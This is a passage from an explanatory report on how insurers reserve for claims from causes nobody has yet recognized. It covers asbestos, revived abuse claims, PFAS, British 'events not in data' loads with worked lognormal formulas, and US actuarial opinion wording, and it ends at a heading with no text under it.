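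Meyers scored each model by the largest gap between the actual spread of outcomes and the ideal even spread. For 200 triangles, a gap above 9.6 percentage points counts as a failure. Mack's method had gaps of 23.1 points for payments and 15.4 for payments plus reserves on known claims. The combined model passed both tests, with gaps of 8.7 and 9.4. This suggests that much of the earlier error came from the choice of model rather than from unforeseeable events, at least for these insurers over ten years. But nearly all the models failed a stricter test that gives more weight to extreme outcomes, which matter most for an insurer's survival.

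The triangle was also a poor guide to which model would work best. Meyers compared a model that links neighbouring accident years with a simpler one that doesn't. The linked model was better at predicting figures held back from the original triangles in only 26 of 200 cases, but it was better at predicting what happened later in 121 of the 200.

A Bayesian model can allow for more uncertainty than the data show, and Meyers chose priors wider than his own beliefs to leave room for surprises. But those priors cover only the general level of losses, differences between accident years, and growth up to age ten. However wide they are, the model makes no forecast for a claim that arrives at age twenty. An actuary could add a term for a hidden cause, but with no claims to estimate it from, its size would come entirely from the prior.

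Models of individual claims use details that a triangle discards. For accident insurance, Richman and Wüthrich added whether each known claim was open or closed, and the reserve for known claims went from 774 too low to 346 too high. A neural network with more details predicted the newest individual claims slightly better, but its total was 1,072 too high, so Richman and Wüthrich preferred the simpler model. For one year of the liability data, the typical error per claim fell from 12.5 to 8.6 when the predictions used claims handlers' estimates and whether each claim was open. None of these details exist for unreported claims, so Richman and Wüthrich still estimate those claims by scaling up from reported ones.

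The formula in Menvouta, Ponnet and colleagues (2022), in *mCube*, makes this limit easy to see. If r claims have been reported and p is the share that should have been reported by now, then

expected unreported claims = r × (1 − p) / p

variance = r × (1 − p) / p²

If no claims have been reported, the formula predicts none. The model also assumes that no claims arrive after the last age in the data, so p reaches 1 by that age and the formula again predicts none. The variance is zero in both cases, so the model includes no allowance for a hidden cause and no uncertainty about one. Menvouta and colleagues nevertheless report that their predictions centred on the true reserve for a real set of bodily-injury claims.

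Better estimates of reporting delays have the same limit. *A Comprehensive, Non-Aggregated, Stochastic Approach to Loss Development* (Korn, 2017) corrects for claims that have not yet arrived, but its method still assumes that late claims follow the same curve as early ones. In one example, claims take an average of 1.5 years to arrive, but those received so far average only 0.93 years because the slowest are still missing. The correction raises the estimate to 1.506 years. In a larger simulation, the method cut the volatility of predictions by more than half compared with standard triangle methods.

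Machine learning can help a model adapt to new patterns. Avanzi, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving*, trained a system that revises its estimate for each claim as new information arrives. It can learn from open claims, while many other methods learn only from settled ones and so give too much weight to claims that settle quickly. On synthetic data, it was competitive with chain ladder and an ordinary neural network. They suggest it may have an advantage when conditions change gradually, but not when they change abruptly. The system makes estimates only for claims that customers have already reported.

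Individual-claim models could be more useful once a hidden cause has produced its first few claims. Richman and Wüthrich point out that their method can use documents such as medical reports. With these, a model might detect that several late claims involve the same injury, as an attentive claims handler would, before the extra cost stood out in the triangle.

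## How large have the missed losses been?

American insurers' most expensive surprises came from asbestos and pollution. AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, estimates that the two will eventually cost the industry $146 billion, including $100 billion for asbestos. By the end of 2024 insurers had paid $123 billion and held another $19 billion in reserve, according to its *Best's Special Report* of December 2025. The later cases with known costs are far smaller, and most of the reserve errors that liability insurers reported in 2024 and 2025 came from familiar kinds of claim.

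### Asbestos and pollution

*Rethinking "Black Swan" Events* (Herbers, 2026) dates the wave of lawsuits to the late 1970s and early 1980s, but much of the harm was far older. Given delays of forty years or more, some people who sued over asbestos in 1980 could have breathed in the fibres before 1940. Swiss Re explains that pollution, too, may take years to seep through the soil into a water supply, and somebody then has to trace it to its source.

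The novelty was partly legal. Herbers, an actuary with 45 years' experience, thinks few people could have predicted the retroactive liability that legislators and judges imposed in the early 1980s. For example, the American Superfund law made companies pay to clean up waste they had dumped long before the law was passed.

Until 1994, most insurers had no reserve for future claims of either kind. Accounting rules allowed one only if a loss was probable and the insurer could reasonably estimate its cost, and insurers argued that they could not estimate it. By then lawsuits had been arriving for more than a decade. An insurer with no asbestos reserve in 1990 was leaving out claims it knew about, though insurers in 1960 may not have known that they would face such claims.

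Herbers puts the net cost at $91 billion from the early 1990s, when the first industry-wide estimates were made, through 2023. That is about half of the industry's surplus at the end of 1994. Surplus is insurers' assets minus their liabilities, and they draw on it when reserves prove too small. AM Best's figures are higher. Insurers paid about $2.4 billion in 2024, according to Risk & Insurance's *A&E Reserves Continue Steady Decline, Even As Asbestos Losses Surge* (2025), and subtracting that from AM Best's total leaves about $121 billion paid by the end of 2023. Payments from before Herbers's starting point may explain some of the difference.

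If $91 billion was half the 1994 surplus, AM Best's full $146 billion is about four-fifths of it. Insurers survived losses that large largely because they could spread the payments over several decades.

Estimates of asbestos losses kept rising long after the problem was widely known. AM Best once put the total at about $65 billion, with only $3 billion still unfunded (World Insurance Report, *US asbestos losses almost "fully funded"*). It later raised its estimate from $75 billion to $85 billion (Claims Journal, *A.M. Best Raises U.S. Asbestos Losses Estimate to $85B*, 2012), and then to $100 billion (Insurance Journal, 2016). AM Best said changes in medical treatment, earlier diagnosis and new litigation strategies made the final cost hard to estimate.

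More than a third of today's estimate was therefore added after AM Best had described the losses as nearly funded. That $35 billion came from underestimating losses from a cause insurers already recognized, so not all of the $146 billion came from failing to recognize a cause. In its 2025 report, AM Best again estimated that about $3 billion of asbestos losses were unfunded. Insurers had reported $1.5 billion of new asbestos losses for 2024, 37 per cent more than the year before.

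### Abuse claims revived by new laws

In 2019 New York gave survivors of childhood sexual abuse more time to sue. Churches, universities and youth groups facing such claims turned to liability policies bought as far back as the 1940s. Lawyers told Carrier Management (2020) that these policies generally covered injuries at a physical location, did not exclude sexual abuse and set no deadline for seeking reimbursement. The insurer Travelers added between $50 million and $100 million to its reserves after the law passed.

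The largest settlements involved the Boy Scouts of America, which had filed for bankruptcy. More than 82,000 people had brought abuse claims by December 2021, according to OPB's *Insurer agrees to $800M settlement in Boy Scouts bankruptcy* (2021). The Hartford (2021) agreed to pay $787 million for claims on policies it had issued mostly in the 1970s, after an earlier deal for $650 million. Chubb (2021) agreed to pay $800 million.

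These sums are larger than the amounts missing from the insurers' reserves. In the last quarter of 2021, Chubb took a charge of $375 million for its settlement. It had said that existing reserves and reinsurance would greatly reduce the net cost. For the quarter of its first deal, The Hartford estimated that the cost of claims from earlier years would rise by about $225 million, which included other items. It expected a charge of $137 million for the second deal. Even if the whole $225 million was for the Boy Scouts, the two amounts total $362 million, so at least $425 million of the settlement must have come from reserves The Hartford already held or from reinsurers.

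In these cases, the new factor was a change in the law. Survivors knew without any scientific discovery that someone had harmed them, but many had run out of time to sue. When a legislature changes the time limit, claims can arrive at once on policies from several decades. The total is not yet final. Bloomberg Law's *Abuse Survivors' Group Calls on Regulators to Investigate Chubb* (2026) reports that the Archdiocese of New York and Chubb were still in dispute in early 2026.

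### PFAS and opioids

PFAS are a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals used in products such as non-stick pans and firefighting foam. The novelty here was largely scientific, because companies sold them for decades before it became widely known that some could cause disease. The science was public before most of the lawsuits. Moody's, which sells a computer model of liability risks, began monitoring PFOS, one of these chemicals, in 2013. Mass litigation began in October 2017, according to Risk & Insurance's *Casualty Insurers Face $100 Billion Reserve Correction As Analytics Lag* (2026).

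The eventual cost of PFAS lawsuits to insurers is uncertain. In November 2024, AM Best kept its combined estimate of asbestos and pollution losses at $146 billion despite these lawsuits (The Insurer, *AM Best maintains ultimate asbestos industry loss pick at $100bn*, 2024). Mealey's Litigation Report (2026) lists PFAS among the types of claim that dominated insurance disputes in 2025.

The opioid claims were new mostly in their legal basis. Doctors had long known that the drugs were addictive, but American cities and states began to sue manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies for the public cost of addiction. How much insurers must pay depends partly on whether courts treat a city's spending as damages for bodily injury, which liability policies normally cover.

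### How much of the error comes from new causes?

Insurers call an increase in their loss estimates for earlier accident years "adverse development". In 2024 they reported $9.98 billion of it in "other liability (occurrence)", a line that includes general liability and umbrella policies. That was the second-worst year for any single line of insurance in two decades, according to S&P Global's *US liability lines report significant adverse reserve development in 2024* (2025). The figure for 2025 was $7.3 billion.

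Insurers mostly blame larger court awards and the outside investors who finance lawsuits. Everest, which raised its reserves in this category by $1.23 billion in 2024, added that court delays during the pandemic had temporarily hidden the trend. These explanations all involve familiar kinds of claims that have become more expensive or arrived late.

The age of the policies gives a rough idea of how much of the 2025 increase could have come from slow, previously hidden causes. Carrier Management (2026) reports that only 14.1 per cent of it, about $1.0 billion, was for accident years before 2016. More than half was for 2021 to 2023. If rising awards explain the increases for recent years, slow new causes account for at most about a seventh of the 2025 error in this line. The true share is probably smaller, because awards for familiar injuries can rise in old accident years too.

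The share can be much larger in other years. In 2021 the oldest accident years accounted for 77.9 per cent of the increase. Revived abuse claims probably made up part of that, because the Boy Scouts settlements came that year. Company accounts do not always separate old causes from newer ones. CNA (2025), for instance, reported an $88 million after-tax charge in one quarter for "legacy mass tort", a label that could cover both.

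These percentages show how much of the error insurers discovered in a given year came from old policies. They exclude losses from any cause that is still unrecognized, because insurers cannot raise their estimates for it.

Asbestos and pollution carry more weight in a longer comparison. Moody's counts more than $35 billion of adverse development in general liability over the past eight years, or about $4.4 billion a year. AM Best's $146 billion for asbestos and pollution averages about $3.2 billion a year over the 45 years from 1980 to 2024, and most of those dollars were worth more than recent ones. By this crude measure, the yearly cost to insurers of two new causes is comparable to that of all the recent errors in general liability.

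Moody's also says that the eight-year total approaches $100 billion when commercial motor insurance is included. That is hard to reconcile with Lockton's *Adverse development, social inflation, and the road ahead for casualty insurance buyers*, which reports that adverse development in commercial motor reached a record $3.7 billion in 2024. Eight years at that level would add less than $30 billion.

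Ordinary errors are frequent but small compared with insurers' reserves. Milliman (2025), an actuarial consulting firm, estimates that insurers raised their estimates for earlier years by $7.8 billion across all liability lines in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of prior reserves. In other lines, insurers often reserve too much. Across all property and liability insurance, estimates for earlier years fell by $18.7 billion in 2025, mainly because insurers had reserved too much for private motor insurance and workplace injuries. According to Carrier Management, the overall estimate fell for the twentieth year in a row in 2025.

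The industry as a whole can therefore absorb a bad year in liability insurance, though a company that sells mostly liability cover cannot draw on another company's spare motor reserves. General liability alone remains unprofitable. Its claims and expenses were 114.7 per cent of premiums in 2025, down from 120.3 per cent in 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *AM Best Maintains Stable Outlook for US Commercial Lines Despite Concerns* (2026). For commercial insurance as a whole, the figure was in the low to mid 90s in the first three quarters of 2026.

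### Risks that insurers had considered and risks they had not

Reserve figures show what insurers got wrong, but not whether insurers do better with risks they have thought about. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) compares insurers' records in cyber, pandemic, nuclear and terrorism insurance and concludes that they price recognized risks competently, even with little data, but fail badly on risks they never considered. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, and uses the comparison to argue for compulsory insurance for AI developers. The company did not fund the research, but it would benefit if people believed insurers can price unfamiliar risks.

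For cyber insurance, Trout relies mainly on the loss ratio (claims divided by premiums). The 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion respectively. That year's loss ratio was still only 32.4 per cent, lower than in previous years, and premiums stayed stable through 2019. Trout infers that insurers had already priced in major attacks.

That inference has two weaknesses. Trout treats a ratio between 40 and 60 per cent as the usual target and anything below 40 as a sign that prices may be too high, so 32.4 per cent suggests cautious pricing more than accurate pricing. The ratio also covers only policies sold as cyber insurance. According to Mealey's, claims for cyber losses under traditional policies used to dominate. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion for NotPetya from its property insurers, nearly half of the insured total,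 and none of that would appear in the cyber ratio. Trout acknowledges that exclusions and limits on payouts also helped to keep cyber insurance profitable.

Nuclear insurance provides better evidence, because researchers can compare the insurers' estimate with what happened later. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years. The latest government-commissioned study at the time had put it at once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure closer. The insurers had very few accidents to go on, although they also capped what they would pay.

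How insurers fared in the COVID-19 pandemic depended on the type of insurance they sold. Life insurers had planned for epidemics using historical data and disease models, and came through fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income took heavy losses, because they had not foreseen long lockdowns and courts rejected some of the exclusions they thought would protect them. Cyber insurers also had a surge in claims as criminals exploited the move to remote work.

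Before September 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism under commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply, and the cost per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

Trout's division between considered and unconsidered risks is less clear than it looks. Insurers had paid for terrorist attacks before 2001, some of which cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Herbers points out that terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, and that there had been more than 300 reported hijackings between 1968 and 1972. Insurers had failed to consider an attack on the scale of those in 2001. Trout similarly treats the high cyber losses of 2020 and 2021 as a failure to foresee the effects of the pandemic, which makes insurers' record on cyber risk itself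 look good. If an analyst can reclassify any badly priced loss as an unconsidered one, the conclusion that insurers price considered risks well becomes true by definition.

A recognized risk can also produce a very large error. In 2008 American insurers raised their reserves for financial and mortgage guarantees by $12.64 billion, more than the 2024 increase in other liability. These policies pay when borrowers default, so the insurers knew defaults could happen, but they underestimated how many borrowers would default at once.

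The comparison also has limited bearing on IBNR. Insurers knew about the attacks of 11 September within hours and about the lockdowns as soon as governments announced them. They had underpriced future events, but no hidden harm had been building up under policies already sold. Asbestos is a closer match for an unrecognized cause, and none of Trout's four cases resembles it.

### Are the famous cases a biased sample?

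People remember asbestos because it was so expensive. They have less reason to remember the several hazards that insurers feared but that caused only small losses. A list of famous cases may therefore make new causes seem more common and more costly than they are.

In the second quarter of 2020 Chubb expected nearly $1.4 billion in claims from the pandemic, according to Insurance Insider US. At the end of 2021 it reviewed those reserves, found them too high, and released $364 million, about a quarter of the total. Insurance Insider US's *Chubb releases $364mn in Covid-19 reserves in Q4* reported that this was the largest such release by a listed insurer up to then. The release almost offset a $375 million charge in the same quarter for the Boy Scouts, an older liability that Chubb had underestimated.

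Lead paint is another example. Mealey's reports that insurance claims over it have declined, as have claims for business interruption during the pandemic. But it also reports that claims over silica, a dust that damages the lungs, have re-emerged in recent years, so a decline in claims over a hazard may be only temporary.

Even asbestos and pollution cost insurers less than some people feared. The earliest estimates of the unpaid cost ranged from $55 billion to $623 billion, with an expected value of $260 billion. They were based on payments that insurers had reported confidentially to AM Best since 1990. Herbers puts the cost that followed at $91 billion. Some payments are still to come, but even AM Best's estimate of the total cost of both causes, past and future, is well below $260 billion. Once insurers recognize a cause, their estimates of its cost can be far too high as well as too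 low.

The same bias affects claims of successful prediction. Moody's says that, besides PFOS, its model identified the pesticide chlorpyrifos and arsenic in baby food, each six years before mass litigation, and addictive software design well ahead of the first major jury verdicts in March 2026. These examples are all successes, and an insurer cannot tell how much to reserve for a newly flagged hazard without knowing how many others the model flagged that never led to mass litigation.

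The objection therefore weakens any estimate of how often a feared hazard becomes a large loss. It weakens the argument about unrecognized causes less, because nobody feared those hazards beforehand, so nobody set aside money that could later prove excessive. A feared hazard that fades offsets losses elsewhere only if the insurer had reserved for it, as Chubb had for the pandemic.

The list of famous cases also leaves out people injured by a cause that nobody ever identifies. These people never claim, so their injuries cost insurers nothing and do not affect whether past reserves were adequate. But leaving them out makes hidden harm look less common than it is, which matters to anyone who uses insurance records to measure harm.

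A fairer estimate of how often new causes become expensive would start with a list of hazards recorded before their outcomes were known. The Latent Claims Working Party's discussion of AIDS in 1990 is one such record, though very short. Moody's could supply a much longer one by publishing every hazard its model has flagged since 2013, with the date and the insured losses that followed.

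## How do actuaries provide for losses that are not in the data?

British insurers must allow for "events not in data" (ENID), possible events that are missing from the historical record, in their reserves. Published figures for this addition are mostly between 2 and 5 per cent of the reserve, and the best-known formula can give less than 1 per cent. American actuaries commonly disclose instead that their projections exclude new kinds of loss. In the six-year example, the insurer held 70 and needed 250, so it would have had to add about 257 per cent.

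### What the British regulator asks for

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, set out its reasoning in *Solvency II* (2014), a supervisory statement usually known as SS5/14. Solvency II is the European Union's solvency rules for insurers, which Britain has kept in amended form. These rules require a reserve to be a "best estimate", the average of all possible future payments, weighted by their probabilities.

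Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the six-year insurer has no hidden cause and needs 70, and a 10 per cent chance that it has one and needs 250. The weighted average is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 250 = 88, but chain ladder gives the most likely outcome, 70. The PRA likewise said that many insurers project forward from historical data, and that projection alone is unlikely to give the required average because the data may not represent every possible future.

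PRA (2024), the version in force since 31 December 2024, keeps this reasoning and the warning that a simple percentage uplift without justification is not an adequate method. It bases the reasoning on the PRA's own rulebook instead of the European directive. The PRA prefers the term "events not in data" to the older "binary events" and "extreme events" because an event can be missing from the data without being extreme or rare.

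Another paragraph requires an insurer that removes an outlier from its data to make an allowance for it, unless the insurer has shown that nothing similar could happen again. This requirement matters for unrecognized causes because their first claims can look like errors.

When the PRA consulted on the original statement, some of the seven respondents found parts of it too burdensome. The PRA answered that its expectations came directly from the Solvency II rules and that it did not prescribe how to meet them, so insurers have to choose a method and defend it.

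European guidance was less clear about whether they needed one. Dreksler, Allen and colleagues (2013), in *Solvency II Technical Provisions for General Insurers*, collected the official texts for a working party of British actuaries. In 2009, the European supervisors' committee advised that estimates based on past data do not contain all possible outcomes, so actuaries must use judgment to add what is missing. But technical specifications issued in 2010 and 2012 suggested that some methods, such as chain ladder, can implicitly allow for all possible scenarios. These methods cannot implicitly allow for a cause that has produced no claims.

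### The load as a balancing amount

Actuaries call the addition an ENID load. Dreksler and colleagues define it as the "balancing amount" that turns an insurer's existing estimate into one that allows for every possible outcome. At a discussion meeting a year earlier, Dreksler described it more bluntly as the difference between a true best estimate "and what you've got" (Dreksler and Kirk, 2012, *Solvency II TPs*).

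Under this definition, the right load depends on what the insurer has already included. Dreksler and colleagues invent two reinsurers, Blinkered Actuary Re and Super Actuary Re, that face the same pending court case. Blinkered's actuary uses only historical data, so the load has to cover the case. Super's actuary has already allowed for the case, so including it in the load would count it twice.

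The load can also be negative, because the historical data will not include a new court ruling that may favour the insurer or a new way of handling claims that may reduce their cost. But an adjustment for a hidden cause of injury can only increase the estimate.

Solvency II splits the best estimate into two provisions, and each needs its own load. The claims provision covers events that have already happened, including those nobody has reported, so harm from an unrecognized cause belongs there. The premium provision covers future events on policies the insurer has already committed to. For an insurer that sells annual policies up to a month before they start, that means events in roughly the next 13 months. A tsunami would affect the premium provision only if it struck within those months, whereas the claims provision may have to cover hidden harm from decades of old policies.

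The definition describes what the load should achieve but not how to calculate it. An actuary who knew the true average would not need a load. In the example, the balancing amount is 18 if the probability of a hidden cause is 10 per cent and 1.8 if it is 1 per cent, and the data in the triangle do not help the actuary choose between those probabilities.

### Scenarios and past surprises

The most direct method is to list things that might go wrong, estimate the probability and cost of each, multiply the two, and add up the results. For the six-year insurer, one scenario with a 10 per cent probability and a cost of 180 gives the load of 18. This load can be correct as an average, but the insurer will have 18 too much if the scenario turns out to be false and will still be 162 short if it is true.

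Lloyd's of London, a market of many separate insurers, gave examples of possible scenarios in guidance it updated in March 2011. Dreksler and colleagues reproduce the list. The health hazards on it are nanotechnology, the sweetener aspartame, electromagnetic fields, genetically modified crops and nuclear waste. It also includes political intervention, wider liability for company directors, meteor strikes and a tsunami in Florida.

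The list shows how hard it is to name the next expensive cause. It omits PFAS and opioids, which were both widely used at the time and later led to mass litigation. It includes "political intervention", which covers the laws that revived old abuse claims but is too broad to price. Lloyd's offered the list only as an illustration, and conceded that assigning realistic probabilities and costs would be almost impossible and that no set of scenarios can cover all possible outcomes.

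An actuary can provide for losses from unrecognized causes, without naming the causes, by using the record of those that insurers failed to foresee in the past. Lloyd's suggested looking back over 30 or 40 years at causes such as asbestos, pollution, contaminated blood products, silicone implants and DES to estimate how often a new cause appears and how much it adds to reserves. Of the common methods, only this one uses evidence about unrecognized causes as a group.

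Suppose the history shows that three new causes came to light in 30 years, and that each had by then done harm equal to 10 per cent of the insurer's reserves. The insurer has to reserve for all the harm that has built up unnoticed. If causes stay hidden for 20 years on average, about two (0.1 a year × 20 years) are at work at any time. If their harm builds up steadily, each will on average have done half of what it will do before anyone notices. The insurer should then add 2 × 10 per cent × ½, or 10 per cent, to its reserves. Multiplying 0.1 causes a year by 10 per cent would give only 1 per cent, because that covers just one average year.

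That figure is unreliable because three events are too few to establish a frequency, and a list of remembered cases leaves out causes that are still hidden. Lloyd's itself cautioned that past events may be a poor guide to future ones. However, the method does account for how long a cause stays hidden, which a simple percentage leaves out.

### Borrowed percentages

Many insurers would like a standard figure. Dreksler and Kirk reported that Lloyd's guidance referred to an indicative range of 2 to 5 per cent. Some insurers were using zero, arguing that their existing methods already allowed for the full range of outcomes.

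A year later, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no reliable benchmarks, and Lloyd's had said that its figures should not be used as benchmarks. Insurers differ in what their estimates already include and in what they cover. For example, a travel insurer needs an allowance for volcanic eruptions only if it covers delays caused by ash.

*Allowing for qualitative risk reserving and capital collide* (2019), from the IFoA, the British actuaries' professional body, still uses a round number. Its worked example adds 5 per cent for ENID, which raises a reserve from 4,705 to 4,940. The example is about combining judgment with a statistical model, and the 5 per cent may be only a placeholder. An insurer that used that figure in its solvency accounts would have to justify it to the PRA.

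Lloyd's also discussed the most common approach in 2011, in which actuaries chose more cautious assumptions throughout and treated the result as covering latent claims. Lloyd's thought Solvency II's transparency requirements would usually rule this out, because nobody could tell how much of the reserve was for missing events.

### The truncated-distribution method

The method that Lloyd's encouraged starts from a probability distribution for the total the insurer will have to pay. The actuary assumes that the historical data represent all outcomes up to some high percentile and none above it. The estimate from those data is then the average of only the outcomes below that percentile, and the load raises it to the average of the full distribution.

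Lloyd's suggested a cut-off at the worst outcome in 200, the 99.5th percentile, to match the level used for setting capital. It described the uplift as the ratio of the true mean to the mean that includes only "realistically foreseeable" events. Krvavych (2015), in *Binary Events Loading for Solvency II Technical Provisions*, notes that the guidance gave no explicit formula and that the industry came to favour two approximations. Lloyd's has since issued new editions of the guidance, including one for 2025 listed on its *Reserving guidance* page.

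Both approximations assume that the total follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that cannot go below zero and has a longer tail on the high side. Write p for the share of outcomes the data represent and v for the standard deviation divided by the mean. The more accurate formula is

load = p / Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − σ) − 1, where σ = √ln(1 + v²)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With p = 0.995, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.576. If the standard deviation is 10 per cent of the mean, σ is 0.0998 and Φ(2.576 − 0.0998) is 0.99336, so the load is 0.995 / 0.99336 − 1, or about 0.17 per cent. If the standard deviation is 20 per cent of the mean, the load is about 0.37 per cent.

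These figures are small because the omitted outcomes are rare and only moderately above the mean. If the true mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, the 99.5th percentile is about 129, and the outcomes above it average about 133, or 33 more than the mean. They have a 0.5% chance of occurring, so leaving them out lowers the estimated mean by about 0.005 × 33, or 0.17. With a standard deviation of 20, the omitted outcomes average about 174, and leaving them out lowers the estimated mean by about 0.37.

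The other approximation replaces the p in the numerator with 1. When p is 0.995, this small change raises the two loads to 0.67 and 0.88 per cent, so an insurer could quadruple its load in the first case by choosing the cruder formula. The formula also gives a load of 0.5 per cent when the standard deviation is zero, even though there is then no tail to restore.

The more accurate formula has a smaller flaw, which Krvavych corrects. The actuary can measure the standard deviation only from truncated data, which vary less than the full distribution. At a cut-off of one in 20 and an observed standard deviation of 20 per cent, the formula gives a load of 2.6 per cent, while the exact load is 3.1 per cent.

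The cut-off affects the load much more. With the same observed standard deviation of 20 per cent, Krvavych's exact load is 0.7 per cent if the data represent everything up to the worst outcome in 100, 1.3 per cent for one in 50, and 3.1 per cent for one in 20. Dreksler and colleagues say there is usually very little evidence for choosing the cut-off.

Kirk, who had worked on the Lloyd's guidance, later described its origins in *ENID Loading* (Kirk and Krvavych, 2016). Actuaries were alarmed about binary events in 2009, and Kirk wanted a simple method that people could explain. One starting assumption was that "surely it can't be a big number". Market data gave indicative loads of 3 to 5 per cent, and Kirk expected better methods to follow.

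Kirk and Krvavych then compared those loads with the theory. If an actuary assumes a lognormal distribution and data that represent outcomes up to the one-in-200 level, the load should be no more than 0.75 per cent. At a typical observed standard deviation of 15 per cent, a load of 3 per cent implies that the data represent outcomes only up to the one-in-12 level, and a load of 5 per cent implies only up to the one-in-eight level.

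They still concluded that the original figures were sensible. That is defensible if the data stop at about one in 20, where their estimates range from 1.3 to 7.8 per cent depending on the shape of the distribution. An insurer with 20 years of records has a weak case for saying that those records represent a one-in-200 outcome. But the insurer would then have to drop the cut-off that Lloyd's suggested and justify another.

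Krvavych also developed a version that does not require a lognormal distribution. The actuary supplies the cut-off, the observed standard deviation and a measure of how skewed, or lopsided, the outcomes are. In one example, the cut-off is one in 20, the standard deviation is 30 per cent and the outcomes are more skewed than in a lognormal distribution. The load is 5.7 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for the lognormal. Changing the curve therefore affects the load much less than changing the cut-off does.

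### Why a longer tail is not a new cause

All these versions extend the pattern of known losses upward to allow for a year in which familiar claims are unusually numerous or expensive. Losses from a hidden cause need not fit that pattern, even as an extreme case, because their size and timing are unrelated to how much motor claims vary.

In the six-year example, the familiar claims never vary, so the standard deviation is zero and the more accurate formula gives a load of zero. The next table compares the methods on the same reserve of 70.

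| Method | Load | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated lognormal, more accurate formula | 0 | 70 |
| Truncated lognormal, cruder formula, cut-off one in 200 | 0.35 | 70.35 |
| Flat 5 per cent | 3.5 | 73.5 |
| One scenario costing 180, probability 10 per cent | 18 | 88 |
| What the insurer needs | 180 | 250 |

Only the scenario method responds to the possible size of the hidden loss, and it does so because the actuary put that size in.

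Even when the data show some variation, the load is still far too small. In year 7, when a tenth of the hidden cost has arrived, chain ladder gives a reserve of 106, and Mack's standard error is about 17, or 16 per cent of the reserve. The more accurate formula gives a load of about 0.3 per cent, which adds 0.3 to a reserve that is 126 too low.

The method can also give the smallest load where the danger is greatest. If two insurers cover the same dangerous product and have the same hidden losses, but one has steady, familiar claims and the other has erratic ones, the second gets the larger load. A third insurer that has steady claims and covers no dangerous product gets the same load as the first.

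### Is a small load worth having?

Kirk and Krvavych defend the load mainly by arguing that leaving it out is worse. They argue that most past reserving failures, including the troubles at Lloyd's in the late 1980s and 1990s, came from events of this kind. A reserve without a load is too low on average, even if nobody knows by how much. They compare an actuary who omits the load because it is difficult to estimate to a baker who delivers a wedding cake without icing and charges full price.

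Dreksler and colleagues accept that an insurer can calculate a load without identifying any events, but they find discussing possible events more valuable than the number. They recommend that underwriters, claims managers, actuaries and reinsurance managers meet to discuss what might affect old claims as well as future ones. The participants can challenge one another's assumptions, and the insurer can check the result from the truncated distribution against their list.

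Such a meeting could help identify a hidden cause, but only after someone has claimed or fallen visibly ill, because until then the participants have nothing to compare. A claims handler may have seen two odd files that mention the same product, while the actuary has seen only a slightly high figure in the triangle. Together they might recognize the cause a year or two sooner.

One of the doubts Dreksler and Kirk raised for discussion in 2012 was whether anybody could validate a load. If new causes surface about once in 30 years, a typical insurer's load will be unnecessary in most years and far too small in the year when one does. Nobody can tell from a decade of results whether a load of 1, 3 or 10 per cent was right. Pooling results from many insurers helps less than it does for ordinary claims, because a cause like asbestos affects most of them at the same time.

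They also asked whether insurers might use the load as a contingency margin. A manager could raise it in a good year and lower it in a bad one to smooth reported profits. European guidance forbids this in principle, because an allowance for uncertainty is supposed to give the true average without an extra margin. In practice, an auditor would struggle to establish whether a change from 4 per cent last year to 2 per cent this year was honest. Written reasons for each change make abuse harder, and both Lloyd's and the working party wanted insurers to document their choices.

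A more basic doubt is whether these losses belong in reserves at all. Insurers also hold capital, which is money beyond their reserves to absorb bad outcomes. Before Solvency II, most companies dealt with rare, costly events when they assessed their capital. This makes practical sense because, if the hidden cause exists, the missing 162 comes mainly from capital and the load of 18 makes little difference.

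But capital cannot fully replace the load. An insurer that ignores a 10 per cent chance of losing 180 overstates its expected profit by 18 and may set its prices too low. Capital calculations can also leave out losses that are not in the data. The PRA warns that recent liability data may contain too few catastrophes that hit many policies at once, so a capital model based only on those data would omit them. Dreksler and colleagues call the combined effect on reserves and capital a "double whammy", because the capital model starts from the reserve and estimates how far it might move.

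The load for missing events is therefore more useful for correcting the average than for helping an insurer survive an unexpected loss. Even for the average, most methods depend on a probability that someone has chosen. A load of 2 per cent shows that the insurer considered missing events, but it is very weak evidence that 2 per cent is enough.

### American opinions disclose the gap

American insurers file a yearly Statement of Actuarial Opinion, in which a qualified actuary judges whether the reserves are reasonable. The American Academy of Actuaries' practice guide, *Statements of Actuarial Opinion on Property and Casualty Loss Reserves* (2009), has an appendix of optional wording that its committee believed to be in common use. In one sample sentence, the actuary states that the projections do not allow for any extraordinary appearance of "new classes or types of losses" that the company's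 past data do not adequately represent, or for losses that nobody can yet quantify.

This sentence describes the limits of chain ladder accurately. With it, the six-year insurer's actuary could report a reserve of 70 without implying that 70 covers everything. The insurer would still hold only 70, while a British insurer with a 5 per cent load would hold 73.5. The two approaches therefore differ more in what the reader learns than in how much the insurer sets aside.

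If an actuary puts the same disclosure in every opinion, readers cannot use it to distinguish an insurer of household contents from one that has covered chemical companies for 40 years. The American professional standard, as the guide quoted it in 2009, addressed this by requiring actuaries to explain significant risks that could make the reserves materially inadequate. It did not require them to add broad statements about courts, politics or the economy, or to list every possible source of uncertainty.

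State regulators wanted more specific comments. For 2009 they expected actuaries to discuss new or unusual exposures that might not appear in a company's loss history, such as service contracts and liability cover for directors. They also expected an actuary who cited the strained economy as a risk to try to quantify its effect. These requirements apply to known exposures with little data, but an actuary cannot comment specifically on a cause nobody has recognized.

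The guide also includes wording for a new insurer with too little claims history. If the actuary knows of no suitable outside data, the opinion can say that no reliable estimate is possible. An insurer exposed to an unrecognized cause of loss can have just as little relevant data, but its long record of familiar claims makes the actuary confident enough to sign off on an estimate.

### Changing the policy instead of the estimate

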